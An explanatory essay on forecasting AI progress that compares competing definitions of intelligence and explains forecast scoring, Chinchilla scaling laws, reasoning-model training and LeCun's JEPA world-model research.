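# Forecasting AI Breakthroughs When Experts Disagree About What Intelligence Is

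## What is being forecast and how intelligence is defined

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how and by when it will be able to do it, and how it will affect people. Governments, investors and AI laboratories plan around these forecasts. The researchers who know the technology best disagree about what intelligence is, and so about which methods will produce the next breakthrough. A breakthrough here is a new method or result that lets AI systems do what earlier methods could not, rather than a steady gain on an existing measure. Some researchers expect today's approach, training ever larger neural networks on ever more data, to provide most of what intelligence requires, while others think it lacks something essential.

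Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Nearly everyone who uses the term defines it a little differently.

### Four targets

Forecasters can predict any of four things about AI, and those who seem to contradict each other are sometimes predicting different things.

- Which method will work. Example: the first AGI will be a large language model, a neural network that learns by predicting text, only bigger than today's.
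- What systems will be able to do. Example: a robot will one day fold laundry as well as a person.
- When they will do it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, project that by 2030, if recent trends hold, leading models will complete most text-based work tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time.
- When society will feel it. Example: AI will push unemployment in some large economy above 10% before 2035.

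Forecasting when an AI system will gain a capability is different from forecasting when society will feel the effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, separates three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Products and workflows then incorporate it. Productivity, jobs or national security measurably change only later. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right.

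Nobody knows how long the gap between adoption and productivity gains will be for AI. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that figure measures only adoption, and fast adoption is weak evidence of how soon firms will reorganize their work around chatbots.

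Forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, can use measurements. A forecaster can plot test scores against time and extend the line without having any opinion about the nature of intelligence. Forecasts about which methods will work have no such line to extend. Anyone who predicts that larger language models will or will not be enough is making a claim about what intelligence requires.

Chollet (2019) recalls in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Given that goal, it seemed enough to write human skills down as rules and human knowledge down as databases, and until the mid-1980s AI textbooks often left out learning altogether. But the way researchers defined the goal did not fully determine their methods. John McCarthy, another pioneer,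 wanted machines that could handle tasks nobody had prepared them for, which sounds like a call for machines that learn, yet he too put his hopes in better knowledge bases.

### Achieving goals in many environments

The best-known formal definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), who wanted a single measure for people, dogs, robots and chatbots. In *Universal Intelligence*, they collected psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

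They define an agent as anything that receives signals and picks actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will show, and a correct guess wins the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a capable agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

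Legg and Hutter then turn the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence", a single number.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
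- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity, because nothing much shorter than the string itself will reproduce it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 30 bits counts for about a millionth as much as one of 10 bits.

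The environments are weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and it is impossible to weight infinitely many things equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

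Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on this measure. It collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is a complex environment, and Deep Blue is useless in every other environment.

The formula's inventors admit that no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accordingly say that building a usable test from the formula is far from straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without the razor, there is no particular reason to weight environments by simplicity, and different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents.

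### Efficiency at acquiring new skills

Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for how an agent acquired its competence. An agent that learns a task quickly can earn the same reward as one whose designers built in the answers. François Chollet, then at Google, considered this the flaw in such measures.

Chollet's argument starts from a lookup table, a program that stores many situations from a video game, each paired with a good move, and answers any new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. The program can master any game that can supply unlimited training data, but it has almost no ability to cope with anything unlike its data, and more data will not change that. Experimenters can therefore raise a program's skill by adding training data or building in knowledge by hand, without making it any better at handling the unfamiliar. Chollet concludes that a machine's skill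 at a task known in advance is no evidence of intelligence. Such skill is decent evidence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning to play it well takes some general ability.

He therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems have the same priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks they could not have anticipated, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

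The formal version distinguishes an "intelligent system", which meets a task and practices it, from the "skill program" it produces, which is a fixed solution to that task. Testing the program measures skill, but intelligence belongs to whatever produced the program. On this view, a hand-written chess engine has no intelligence of its own, because the engineers produced it.

Chollet also rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted. He argues that human intelligence is general only in the way that human fitness is. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding short routes through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He therefore thinks a measure of intelligence should specify its range of tasks, and he chooses tasks that matter to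 people. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles that require only the basic notions of objects, agents, number and space that humans seem to be born with, which he would also build into machines.

Chollet presents this as one possible definition, and others have questioned it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that so broad a concept can be reduced to learning efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) questions the test, because a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzles may end up measuring skill at those puzzles rather than intelligence.

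Legg and Hutter are closer to Chollet than the formulas suggest. They too write that handling a hard problem immediately reflects experience rather than intelligence, and under their measure an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns. They differ from Chollet in that he counts prior knowledge against an agent when measuring its intelligence, and they do not.

### Doing the work

Companies and survey designers mostly set both theories aside and define their milestones by the work machines can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a stricter standard that is met when "unaided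 machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that outperformed humans at everything except plumbing would easily meet OpenAI's standard but not the survey's.

Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) concerns capability, not deployment. The same instruction applies to their other main question, about the full automation of labor, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues read that question as also requiring deployment, which the wording rules out. The two questions are logically almost equivalent, so Grace and colleagues were surprised that the answers were 69 years apart. Respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

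The same label can also have different meanings. HLMI in AI Futures' *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers only cognitive tasks, so a forecast about it is easier to fulfil than one about the survey's HLMI. Many definitions of AGI come from the companies that sell the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns that each company's definition becomes tied to what its own product does well.

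People who disagree about methods can still agree on a definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas such as reasoning, memory and perception. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's most persistent critics. GPT-4 scored 27% on their scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. A shared scale lets the two sides debate how to reach 100% while agreeing on what that score would mean.

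### One machine, several verdicts

A hypothetical company spends ten years recording what people do at work in nearly every occupation, then builds a machine called Archive, with robot bodies where the job needs them. Archive matches each new situation to the nearest one on record and does what the best worker did. Because most paid work resembles earlier paid work, Archive can do most of it without supervision and better than the average employee.

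Somebody teaches Archive a card game invented the night before. A ten-year-old plays it passably after five hands, but Archive, which has nothing similar on record, still plays badly after five thousand.

Archive is AGI under the definition in OpenAI's charter. It is not HLMI under the survey's definition, as long as at least one paid task somewhere requires people to learn something as new as that card game. Chollet would call it barely intelligent, because it is a very large version of his lookup table and its skill comes from the company's recordings. Its score on Legg and Hutter's measure depends mostly on simple, unfamiliar environments like the game with the biased coins, because the jobs it does are complex environments and, like chess, have tiny weights. The story leaves open whether Archive can adapt to those simple environments. It would score well if it can, but near the bottom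 with Deep Blue if it can only replay its records.

A clever child gets the opposite results, learning fast and doing hardly any economically valuable work.

The verdicts also imply different methods. A laboratory should buy more recordings if it is aiming at the charter's definition, but should stop buying them if it is aiming at Chollet's, because recordings will never be enough to meet that definition.

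### Scoring a forecast

If an event forecast at 70% doesn't happen, that doesn't refute the forecast, so judging such forecasts requires many of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen.

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

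Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and seventy of them happen. The average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. Had the forecaster said 90% each time, the average would have been 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. In general, forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe, which is the main reason for squaring the errors. Calibration alone is a weaker achievement, because someone who gave 100% to the seventy events that happened and 0% to the other thirty would be just as well calibrated as the forecaster who said 70% throughout, but would have a perfect score of zero.

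A claim without a deadline can't be scored by squared error. "Machines will one day do every human job" may come true, but it can never be scored as a 0, because it could always still happen later. "Machines will never truly understand language" has the reverse problem, because it can never be scored as a 1. Such claims also usually come without a probability, so there is no difference between forecast and outcome to square.

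A forecast needs a test for whether the event has happened, as well as a date and a probability. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. By contrast, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of a new Anthropic model, defines AGI as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, then judges the model "almost" there. The definition gives readers a basis for disputing that judgment.

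Forecasting platforms have to specify concrete tests for AGI in advance. Sarma and colleagues note that a concrete test is narrower than the idea behind it and often easier to pass, which probably makes the platforms' dates for AGI earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions.

Even a well-specified forecast of AGI yields only one outcome to score. One person might give AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and another 60%. If it arrives by then, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.49 and 0.16. If it does not, they are 0.09 and 0.36. Either way, the outcome was only about twice as likely under the better forecast as under the other, which is too little to show who understood the matter better. A good record has to come from many smaller questions with nearer dates.

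Claims about method are the hardest to turn into forecasts that can be scored. One example is "scaling will not produce AGI", where scaling means training a model with more computing power, data and parameters while leaving the method largely unchanged. For this claim to be scored, a forecaster has to pick a date, a probability, a test for AGI and a rule for how much the method can change before the result no longer counts as scaling. An opponent with a different theory of intelligence can reject both the test and the rule.

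## The view that learning plus computing power is enough

Some leaders of the largest AI laboratories believe that today's approach lacks nothing essential. They expect a general learning method to keep improving as it gets more computing power and more to learn from, until it can do whatever people can. They think nobody has to understand intelligence before building it, because machines acquire it by learning.

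### The bitter lesson

The standard historical argument for this view comes from Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to give it more human knowledge. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake programs that depend on what their designers knew. He gives four main examples.

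- Chess. Deep Blue's 1997 victory relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not how people played.
- Go. Researchers again put enormous effort into avoiding search. Success came 20 years later than in chess, when programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves.
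- Speech recognition. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Statistical programs that did much more computation beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
- Vision. Early programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced them.

Sutton argues that in each case built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search and learning on a larger scale.

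Sutton chose these cases himself and does not look for exceptions. The vision example also supports his argument less clearly than the others do. He grants that modern networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, and some assumptions about which changes to an image don't matter. Both are human insights about images. The history supports building in much less human knowledge than researchers wanted to, but it doesn't show that they should build in none.

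Sutton would find even Chollet's short list of notions to build into machines too long, since he names space, objects and multiple agents among the things researchers should stop building in. He argues that the world's complexity is endless, so designers should build in only the methods that can discover it.

### What the laboratory heads claim

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he reached much the same conclusion in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still believes it, in an interview titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He holds that clever new techniques matter little compared with only about seven things: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two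 technical factors that keep the calculations stable. An objective is the score that training is meant to improve, such as how well a model predicts text or whether it reaches a goal.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman was blunter in April 2026. In the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI." He thought OpenAI was 70% to 80% of the way to AGI as he defined it. The Decoder called this a bold claim, since researchers still dispute whether models trained mainly on text can understand the world. Brockman sounded less certain later in the interview, when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models. He answered "absolutely, yes" and said that a company has to make a bet.

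Neither Brockman nor Amodei formally defines intelligence, but Brockman comes close when he says that deep learning finds the underlying rules that generated the data and then applies them in new contexts. Amodei gives an example from an early language model. Someone gave it a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern by doing a rough linear regression, although the list was new to it.

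This idea of intelligence leaves out how much experience the learner needed. Amodei concedes that models train on trillions of words, far more than any person sees, but he calls this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He places training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, whereas a model starts from random numbers. Chollet's definition allows that defense because it takes prior knowledge into account, but anyone making the defense would have to measure how much evolution supplied.

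### A formula for prediction error

The most precise evidence for the view is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigned the correct token a probability of one in seven every time would have a loss of ln 7, about 1.95.

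Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable: nobody can be sure how a stranger's sentence will end.
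- A/N^a is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters. Even a perfectly trained network of that size would fall this far short of the ideal.
- B/D^b is the penalty for limited training, since the model sees only a sample of text and takes only so many steps to learn from it.
- The exponents a and b set how quickly the penalties shrink. With a = 0.34, ten times more parameters divides the size penalty by 10^0.34, or about 2.2.

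The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The table applies them to Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, and to a hypothetical model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
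| Size penalty, A/N^a | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Data penalty, B/D^b | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

At a loss of 1.94, the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens. The number is 6.1 at a loss of 1.81 and 5.4 for the ideal predictor.

The Chinchilla language model confirmed a forecast made from a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a laboratory with ten times as much computing power should make its model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, which meant that existing models were too large for the text they had been trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute (total arithmetic operations) as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and about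 four times the text. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. But the earlier scaling law had misled laboratories, which had been building models in the wrong proportions.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had added to the error. With the revised constants, the two losses in the table become 1.97 and 1.89. The original prediction of 1.81 is slightly below the revised E, the lowest loss an ideal predictor could achieve, though that E is uncertain by about 0.03. The revised formula still supports the advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla.

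Other work suggests that the formula's general form holds more widely than its specific constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted it to a different collection of text and got different constants. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents for models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap widens between the models used to fit it and those it predicts. The formula is therefore least reliable for the predictions forecasters most want, which are about models far larger than any yet built.

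### The rising cost

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to adjust the parameters. Training ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text therefore takes a hundred times as much compute. In the table, that hundredfold increase halves the part of the loss above the ideal, from 0.25 to 0.12. Halving it again would take another hundredfold increase.

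Sutton's argument relied on computation getting cheaper, but laboratories are also buying far more of it. Brockman says that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train GPT-6 Astra, and that no earlier OpenAI training run had used so many.

Amodei is limiting Anthropic's spending on computing power because of the cost. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so the company has to order computing power before it knows what its revenue will be. If it ordered enough to match $1 trillion in revenue and brought in only $800 billion, Amodei says, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) contrasts his caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year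 that the largest data-center companies are committing.

Cost is mainly an objection to fast timelines. It could refute the view itself only if the money ran out before the models became good enough for their revenue to fund their successors. The formula can't be used to predict whether that would happen, because it doesn't include the economic value of a lower loss.

### The limited supply of text

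The formula also shows why data matters. An infinitely large model trained on only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have no size penalty, but the data penalty of 0.163 would remain. With the original constants, its loss would never fall below 1.85. The finite model in the table, trained on ten times more text, has a lower loss.

The supply of human-written text is limited. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Even Chinchilla went through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training. Commercial pressure makes the shortage worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the cost of training. Companies also pay to run their models, so they train smaller ones on much more text.

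Laboratories can train a model on the same text more than once, but the formula is little help in predicting the results because it describes models trained on their text roughly once. A second pass presumably improves a model less than the first.

Amodei's list includes data as well as computing power, so he can hardly deny that a shortage of data would hurt progress. His view could still be right if models can learn from something other than human writing. The Go programs in Sutton's essay learned by playing against themselves, and language models now have a similar way to learn.

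### Practice on tasks that a computer can check

The biggest change since 2024 has been the growth of a second stage of training. After learning to predict text in the first stage, pre-training, a model practices solving problems by reinforcement learning. For example, it attempts a math problem many times. A program checks each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. No person has to write out a solution, so the supply of training material depends on how many problems people can find and check. This eases the shortage of text for mathematics and programming but helps much less with poetry.

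Models trained this way, which laboratories call reasoning models, also compute for longer before they answer. They write out their working, which lets them break a problem into steps, detect mistakes and try again. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model does roughly a hundred times more computation when it writes 10,000 tokens of working than when it answers in 100 tokens. Laboratories can therefore improve an answer by using more computation on that question, without making the model larger.

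Pre-training is still useful. Brockman says a better pre-trained model learns faster during the second stage, reinforcement learning, and makes fewer mistakes while it practices. But the cost of running the model matters more than it used to, because reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt huge numbers of problems.

Amodei insists that reinforcement learning is "actually just the same" as pre-training. He says other companies have published results in which math-contest scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so that each doubling adds about the same number of points, and that Anthropic sees this across a wide variety of tasks. Patel points out that there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of what Amodei describes the way Besiroglu and colleagues checked the Chinchilla constants. They could find the errors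 in those constants because Hoffmann and colleagues had published a chart of their results.

### Lower error and general ability

A model could get better at predicting text without getting better at everything people call intelligence. L(N, D) relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. It doesn't measure the ability to run a laboratory or fix a boiler, so the claim that lower loss will lead to AGI needs separate evidence.

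There is some evidence that models that predict text better also do better on other tasks. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in many subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. But Amodei recalls that GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, learned from a narrow range of literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other tasks. In his account, broad generalization began with GPT-2, which learned from a wide sample of the internet. He expects a similar change in reinforcement learning, with models generalizing well beyond what they practiced as training expands from math contests to code and many other tasks.

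Patel asked why, then, companies were building practice environments for individual office programs. Amodei replied that the goal is to give models enough variety to generalize, not to cover every skill. If he is right, each new skill should need less special training than the last. Sutton has since become a critic of language models, and Patel paraphrased his objection as a suspicion that laboratories are scaling the wrong thing.

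The psychologist Gary Marcus objects to treating scaling laws as laws. R&D World quotes him calling them "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and adding that Moore's Law ran out. He is right that a fitted curve is not guaranteed to hold. His examples of failure, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, are weaker evidence, because a model can disappoint users even if its loss falls as predicted. He was also speaking in October 2025, almost a year before Astra.

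Amodei himself has doubts about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He says skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over substantially to others, though he can imagine that transfer stopping short. Brockman hopes to make more tasks checkable by having AI systems grade work against written criteria, but this will work for poetry only if the grader can recognize a good poem.

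### Whether it is still the same method

Whether reasoning models are the old method scaled up or a new one depends on how the method is described. Amodei's list already included reaching a goal as a possible objective, so by his account little has changed. They also fit Sutton's 2019 essay, since trying several lines of reasoning resembles search, and practicing against a checker resembles a Go program playing itself. But L(N, D) has no term for reinforcement learning or for time spent reasoning, so nobody could have used it in 2022 to predict what reasoning models would do. They count as a breakthrough if they can solve problems that pre-training alone could not.

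Brockman describes the method even more broadly. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he dismisses two questions as "details": whether a future system will be a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and whether it will store memories in its parameters or in written notes. He recalls that two years earlier, people would have said models needed to take in extremely long documents at once. Instead, models with shorter inputs have got surprisingly far by writing notes to themselves. Amodei similarly says the overall pace was about what he expected, give or take a year or two, but he is not sure he would have predicted how central coding became.

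If their recollections are accurate, confidence in learning and computing power has been a better guide to how fast AI would improve than to which methods would improve it. The broad version of the view is also hard to refute, because almost any successful learning system would confirm it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but it quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says the field has returned to an "age of research", only "with big computers". If a new method succeeded, he could call it a research breakthrough while Brockman called it a detail.

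### What its holders expect next

People who hold this view expect, among other things, that AI will become able to do most things a person can do with a computer. Amodei said in February 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of this ability, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months, and Brockman said in September that, in his view, Astra had reached that point. Amodei also expects models to handle much longer inputs, which he considers an engineering problem, and sees a good chance that they will learn continually on the job within a year or two. Others who hold this view base their forecasts more on measured trends in the length of tasks that models can complete, or on AI systems speeding up AI research.

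Patel believes that learning on the job matters more than Amodei thinks. A human video editor spends months learning Patel's tastes and those of his audience. A language model does a passable job of choosing clips, but it doesn't improve with his feedback as an employee would. Amodei answers that a model can read in minutes what a new employee takes months to absorb. Patel suspects that this works for programming because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know, and that few other jobs have such a record.

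Amodei's main prediction is a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the same computer interfaces as people. He puts the probability at about 90% within ten years and roughly 50% within one to three. In 2023 he told Patel that in three years it would be hard to tell an AI system from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true, but had expected a system that good to automate large parts of white-collar work.

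## The view that something essential is still missing

The best-known critics of the scaling view mostly accept that larger models have kept improving. They deny that more computing power and data will ever be enough, and they disagree with each other about what else a machine needs. Yann LeCun thinks it needs a model of the physical world. Rich Sutton and David Silver think it has to keep learning from its own actions. François Chollet wants machines that write a small program for each new problem, and Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

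### LeCun's world models

LeCun won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years before he left in late 2025. He puts a world model at the center of intelligence, meaning an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. A system with a good one can simulate possible actions and choose the best. In an interview quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), LeCun says language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions". Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his favorite comparison, that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

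LeCun thinks that training a network to learn from video by predicting the next frame, as language models predict the next token, wastes most of the network's resources. In a film of a windy field, the network has to predict every pixel, even though nobody can predict where each blade of grass will be a second later. Language models mostly avoid this problem because their vocabulary is finite, so they can give every possible next token a probability, whereas nobody can list every possible next frame.

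In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It converts each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the next embedding instead of the next image. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, built a small version that learns from recordings of images and actions, without labels or rewards.

1. A network called the encoder compresses the current image into an embedding z(t) of 192 numbers.
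2. A second network, the predictor, takes z(t) and the action that followed, and outputs a guess, ẑ(t+1), at the next embedding.
3. The encoder compresses the real next image into z(t+1).
4. Training adjusts both networks to bring the guess and the real embedding closer together.

These steps alone have a useless solution. If the encoder turns every image into the same 192 numbers, the predictor is always right and has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and avoiding it has been the main difficulty in training JEPAs. Maes and colleagues avoid it by adding a penalty to the loss:

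Loss = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

- The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one.
- Z is a large batch of embeddings. SIGReg(Z) measures how far they are from forming a round, bell-shaped cloud. It projects them onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values along each direction follow a normal distribution. A collapsed encoder puts every embedding at one point, which earns a heavy penalty.
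- λ is the weight of the penalty, normally 0.1.

Neither term requires the network to reconstruct the image, so the encoder can discard whatever the predictor can't predict. For example, it can discard the grass as long as it keeps the ball rolling across it.

To make the system act, a person gives it a picture of the goal. The system encodes that picture and its current view, generates random action sequences, and uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead. It keeps the sequences whose predicted results are closest to the encoded goal, generates variations on them, and repeats the process. It then carries out the first few actions and plans again from the new view.

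LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a model that uses a large ready-made image encoder. Maes and colleagues also measured its prediction error when something unexpected happened in a scene. The error rose sharply when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when an object changed color, so the model seems to have learned more about where things are than about how they look. These tests all used simple simulations, and the model plans only a short way ahead because its errors accumulate. *FF-JEPA* (2026) found that LeWorldModel fails on a longer version of a task that involves pushing a block into place.

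### From watching video to moving a cup

The approach has also worked on real robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger network on over a million hours of internet video to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a predictor that takes actions into account. The resulting system could pick up and move objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no data. Predicting embeddings is also faster than generating pixels. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a planner that generates pixels takes about four minutes.

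But V-JEPA 2 needed people to give it pictures of intermediate steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested the same planner with only a picture of the final result, and it never succeeded in picking up an object and putting it down in the right place. That task requires movements that temporarily take the robot further from the goal, and the planner rejects them. The paper's remedy was to add a second predictor, which predicts further ahead and sets intermediate goals for the first.

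| Success rate on a real robot arm | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 planner | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Same planner with intermediate goals | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| π0.5, the best rival on cup and box | 68% | 36% | not reported |

The competing system, π0.5, is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. With 50 trials per object, the two systems' results differed by one trial on the cup and twelve on the box. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because π0.5 received its goals in words and the hierarchical planner used roughly 77 times less training data.

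*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) went further by giving each level of planning its own embeddings. With three levels, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in a maze 73% of the time, compared with 18% for a single level. The higher levels kept track of the robot's position but lost the details of its legs, although nobody had programmed them to. Leg movements are too fast to predict over long stretches, so training discards them. LeCun's theory predicts this, but it happened only where some things change much faster than others, and the simulated handling tasks showed little of it. Zhang and colleagues also compared plans with video of real robots, but no robot carried the plans out.

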